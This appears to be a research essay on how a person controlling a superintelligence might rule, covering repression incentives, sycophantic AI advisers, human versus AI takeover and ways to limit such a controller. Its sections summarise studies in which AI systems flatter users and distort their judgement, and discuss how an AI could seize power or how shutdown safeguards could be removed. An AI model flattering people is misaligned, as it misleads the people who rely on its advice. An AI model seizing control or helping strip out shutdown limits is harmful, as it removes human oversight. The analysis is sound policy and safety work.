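A controller whom nobody can overthrow has no reason to fear punishment, unlike the rulers in the models of Basu and of Larcom and colleagues. But AI could make repression easy while people are still able to rebel, and during that time a controller would still have reason to fear punishment.

In the simplified example based on Larcom and colleagues' model, repression cost the ruler two units of rents and cut his yearly risk of losing office by 25 percentage points, so it was worthwhile only if his stock of wrongdoings was above 8. If AI surveillance had the same effect for 0.1 units, even a ruler with a nearly clean record would repress, because the threshold would fall to 0.4. If his risk without repression later fell to 0.1%, a ruler with a stock of 28 could save at most 0.028 units by repressing, less than the 0.1 it would cost. Repression could therefore rise steeply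 as AI improved and fall once the ruler's control was complete.

That calculation includes only the punishment, but an ageless ruler would also lose the rest of his reign. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, halving the risk would raise his expected reign from 1,000 years to 2,000. A ruler who cared about years that far away might keep hunting for threats when hardly any were left.

A lack of arrests wouldn't show that he ruled mildly, either. MacAskill expects that a ruler with advanced technology could choose the preferences of new AI systems, and probably of people's children too. If citizens could never want to rebel, he wouldn't need to watch them.

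### No supporters to reward

A controller who doesn't need anyone's loyalty to stay in power has less reason to purge his supporters, but also less reason to provide for them or for anyone else.

Olson's argument for building roads weakens as well, because it assumes that a ruler's income depends on his people's work. *How to Make the Future Better* (MacAskill) suggests that the labour of superintelligent systems could quickly make up more than 99% of the economy. If people produced the other 1%, a road that made them all 10% more productive would raise national income by only 0.1%, and the ruler would gain more by building another power station. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over states and economies because AI had replaced their work, even if nobody seized power.

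On the other hand, a controller could easily afford to be generous. If 1% of his revenue could keep everyone comfortable, he might pay it out of even mild goodwill. He would never have to put survival ahead of his own aims, as Thorsen thinks threatened dictators must, so his character would matter more than any past ruler's.

MacAskill fears that the people most likely to become global dictators are also more likely to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. This is plausible, but the contest for power would be new, and someone who gained control by running an AI company would have needed different qualities from an officer who led a coup.

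All this assumes a controller who no longer depends on other people. Until then he needs engineers, people to run power stations and chip factories, and probably soldiers. They know he will soon be able to replace them, so they have a reason to stop him while they can, and he has a reason to strike first. The early years could therefore look like an ordinary dictatorship with higher stakes.

### Time and the ageing mind

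An ageless controller would have good reason to invest for the long term, but he would invest in whatever he wanted to have in a thousand years, and other people might not benefit.

If the treatment preserved his body but not his brain, an obedient AI might be more dangerous than the aides who governed for Brezhnev and Wilson. Aides can quietly drop a confused order, but an AI that obeyed every instruction would carry it out.

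To guard against senility, a ruler could have his AI check important decisions with a stored copy of his younger mind. Finnveden and colleagues describe a similar method for keeping an institution's aims from drifting, in which the institution restarts an unchanged copy of an earlier mind and asks for its judgement. This would protect the ruler by making him permanently rigid, since he would still need his younger self's approval five hundred years into his reign.

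A person who controls a superintelligence might also be able to edit his own mind. MacAskill gives the example of a religious zealot who makes himself incapable of ever doubting his faith. Rulers may become stubborn with age or habit, but none so far has been able to guarantee that he would never change his mind.

### Power without contradiction

A controller would still have a human mind, so any psychological effects of power should carry over, such as the reluctance to take advice that See and colleagues found. The Zambian politicians' greater readiness to return favours might not carry over, because a controller wouldn't need anyone's favours.

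MacAskill adds that moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people have to justify themselves to those who disagree. A dictator can avoid that debate altogether. Decades without being contradicted would probably make a controller more self-assured, though nobody has tested this.

### Would an AI adviser tell him the truth?

A rival couldn't bribe an AI that wanted nothing for itself. In Egorov and Sonin's model, the reward R for betraying the ruler would then be zero, so even a perfectly competent adviser would report honestly. The AI would also have no career to protect, so the ruler could have an excellent adviser without giving up loyalty.

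Yet even without fear, AI systems already tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. One likely cause is that companies train them to produce answers that users like, and users like agreement.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

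They then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. One version affirmed people about as often as commercial models did, and the other was modified not to. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted it more and rated the quality of its answers about 9% higher. The published version, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), covers three experiments with 2,405 people and finds that a single conversation with a flattering AI can reduce people's willingness to take responsibility.

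Flattery seems to affect political opinions too. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four models. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, the researchers concluded that people prefer flattering AI and fail to notice the flattery.

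Managers are closer to rulers than the people in these experiments are. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and confident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to their peers became more cautious and accurate. But they forecast only one share price, and the chatbot may have misled them without flattering them.

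*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a much more reassuring result. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, on subjects such as investments, charity and public policy. After saying which way they were leaning, some decided alone, while others first talked to either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, and made answers more accurate where a correct answer existed. The extra-sycophantic chatbot moderated people less, but it didn't make their choices more extreme than those of people who had no advice. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted that the ordinary chatbot would push people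 further apart.

The results conflict less than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with a more critical one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering AI with no AI. Flattering advice can be worse than honest advice but still better than no advice, if it mentions things the user hadn't thought of. The two teams also seem to disagree about what people like, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Perhaps people want about as much flattery as commercial models already provide. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more flattery.

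But a dictator isn't limited to the AI that companies sell. A superintelligence trained on one man's approval could learn exactly which criticisms he tolerated. He also makes many decisions in a row, so small errors can build up. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a model in which even a perfectly rational user can come to believe false things, as the AI endorses a hunch, the user proposes a bolder version, and the AI endorses that too.

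A ruler who wrongly believes that his adviser is honest can become too sure of himself. Suppose an honest adviser would agree with him 80% of the time when he is right and 30% of the time when he is wrong. The ruler will then think each agreement multiplies the odds that he is right by 8/3. If he starts with even odds, three agreements in a row make him 95% sure. But if the adviser would have agreed whatever he said, the odds should still be even.

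Flattery from an AI may also put him off human critics. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) bases the finding in its title on five studies with 3,075 people. In one, participants talked every other day for three weeks to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. That is a short time, but a ruler who already finds his ministers tiresome could easily stop seeing them.

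### Could a superintelligence be candid?

Sycophancy in AI is avoidable. Cheng and colleagues made a model less sycophantic, and Conlon and Schwardmann made another more sycophantic. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a low-sycophancy chatbot corrected more of novices' false beliefs during problem-solving than a high-sycophancy one did.

A controller might well want candour, because bad advice would make it harder for him to get what he wants. He could test his adviser with questions whose answers he already knew. He could also use a method that Finnveden and colleagues propose for detecting changes in an AI's values, giving several copies the same evidence in different orders and comparing their conclusions. If he hid his own opinion from all the copies, they couldn't flatter him by agreeing with it. Human advisers can't forget a ruler's opinion once they know it, but he could restart the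 AI as a copy that had never heard his.

However, a person who controlled a superintelligence would also decide how candid its advice was. A ruler who dismissed honest ministers could just as easily instruct the AI to be less frank. Even honest advice wouldn't necessarily change his decisions, just as Peng Dehuai's letter didn't change Mao's. Better advice could prevent blunders, such as a famine nobody intended, but it wouldn't prevent harm that a cruel ruler wanted, and a truthful adviser could still help him inflict it more efficiently.

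### How far can we extrapolate?

The longest tenures in the modern data last a few decades, so any claim about a reign of centuries depends on extending a curve beyond the point where anyone has been able to check it. Extending Melnick and colleagues' logarithmic curve to year 1,000 gives a fall in total rewards of 0.39 standard deviations, which is still small, while extending their estimate for the first decade in a straight line gives a fall of about 14 standard deviations, which is absurd.

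Every ruler in these studies depended on other people, and more data on long reigns wouldn't change that. Stalin needed policemen, and Mobutu needed soldiers and someone to sell his copper. Even the apparent effects of personalism come from rulers who were only less constrained than others. We may not be able to infer how someone who needs nobody would behave by comparing a ruler who needs a hundred people with one who needs ten.

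The evidence also comes entirely from humans, so it doesn't show how an AI would rule if it seized power for itself. It can inform only the human side of a comparison between the two.

### Would a human or an AI be worse?

Davidson (2025) tentatively disagrees with people who argue that a human takeover of the world would be better than an AI takeover. He calls his paper, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough research note.

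Davidson thinks an average AI would probably live up to human moral standards better than an average human. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, while developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour and can monitor them much more closely. He also thinks an AI is less likely than a human dictator to torture people out of sadism or revenge. He expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer catastrophic mistakes than a human would, although a human who followed AI advice could avoid them too.

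But an AI that seized power would be an unusual one, because its takeover would be a sign that its training had gone badly wrong. People know roughly what humans value, such as love, friendship and games, but know much less about what a future AI would value. Suppose we score how good values are, and humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while AI systems average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. If only those scoring below −1 seize power, the humans who do so average about −1.5 and the AI systems about −2.8. In this example, the AI systems that seize power have worse values than the humans who do, even though AI systems have better values on average.

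Davidson doubts that takeovers work like this. He thinks whether an AI seizes power depends mainly on whether it accepts human control, and only partly on how good its other aims are. If the two were entirely unrelated, the AI systems that took over would still average 1. But he admits that future systems may get most of their training from automated tasks that reward success, and much less from training in kindness, and that such systems might fill the future with things of little value to anyone.

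In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, a commenter says he and others had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover is probably better in expectation than AI takeover. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, another commenter points out that a person who uses AI to seize power has to trust it and can't easily use other humans to control it at the same time. An attempt at human takeover could therefore end in AI takeover.

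Davidson also suggests that people often behave badly because it helps them to get or keep power, so a ruler might behave better once his position was secure. Models of dictators by Basu and by Larcom and colleagues support this. But security would not improve a ruler who was cruel because he enjoyed it, and the obituaries in Thorsen's study rarely described a change of motive. Even if a human controller would be terrible, that wouldn't show that an AI would be better.

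### Who could make a controller leave?

A person who controls a fully obedient superintelligence could ignore the courts, crowds and allies that make some presidents leave on time, so any limit would have to restrict what the superintelligence obeys.

The AI might enforce a fixed term. MacAskill describes how a government could train an AI to enforce a constitution, give it authority over all military and police systems, and keep copies of the original to check that later versions haven't changed. Such an AI could stop obeying the controller when his term ended. But this works only if he can't retrain it, so someone else would have to build in the limit before he took over.

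The right length for a term would also depend on the AI's speed. If the AI worked 50 times as fast as people, it would do 200 years of human work in a four-year term. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests that a law could expire after a set amount of computation instead of a set number of years. Hamilton's warning about last terms would still apply, because a controller who knew he had to leave could spend his final months arranging to stay rich, safe and influential.

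Several people could share control instead, so that the AI acted only if most of them agreed. If each of five people had an independent 10% chance of being willing to join a power grab, the chance that at least three were willing would be below 1%. In practice they would influence each other, and one might get rid of the rest, as Gaddafi did with his council of twelve officers. Five people who stayed on good terms could also agree to exclude everyone else.

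Shared control is most likely to last if each party has something the others need. MacAskill favours a project run by several countries, and notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan hold important parts of the supply chain for computer chips. This would give them bargaining power while AI was still developing, but they might lose it once an AI could build the same factories elsewhere. He also thinks countries could have AI systems enforce a treaty between them, if each country could inspect the others' systems well enough to know what those systems would obey.

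If the controller's authority expires unless it is renewed, opponents don't have to remove him. Jefferson wanted every law and constitution to expire after 19 years. A more recent example is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. According to MacAskill, the temporary start helped persuade other countries to join.

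Renewal votes protect people only if the voters are free to refuse. A controller could choose voters as compliant as the Chinese legislators who abolished the presidential term limit in 2018, or have a superintelligence persuade the voters. The AI could instead be designed to shut down unless an outside body sent it a new code every year, but the controller might try to copy the system and remove that requirement. The outside body would also have to be willing to withhold the code during a war, when shutting down the AI could endanger everyone.

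The date of the first renewal vote may matter most. In MacAskill's example, the rulers use their first ten years to secure the next twenty, so a vote after 19 years would come well into the second stage. A vote would be more likely to remove a controller if it came while he still needed his engineers and soldiers.
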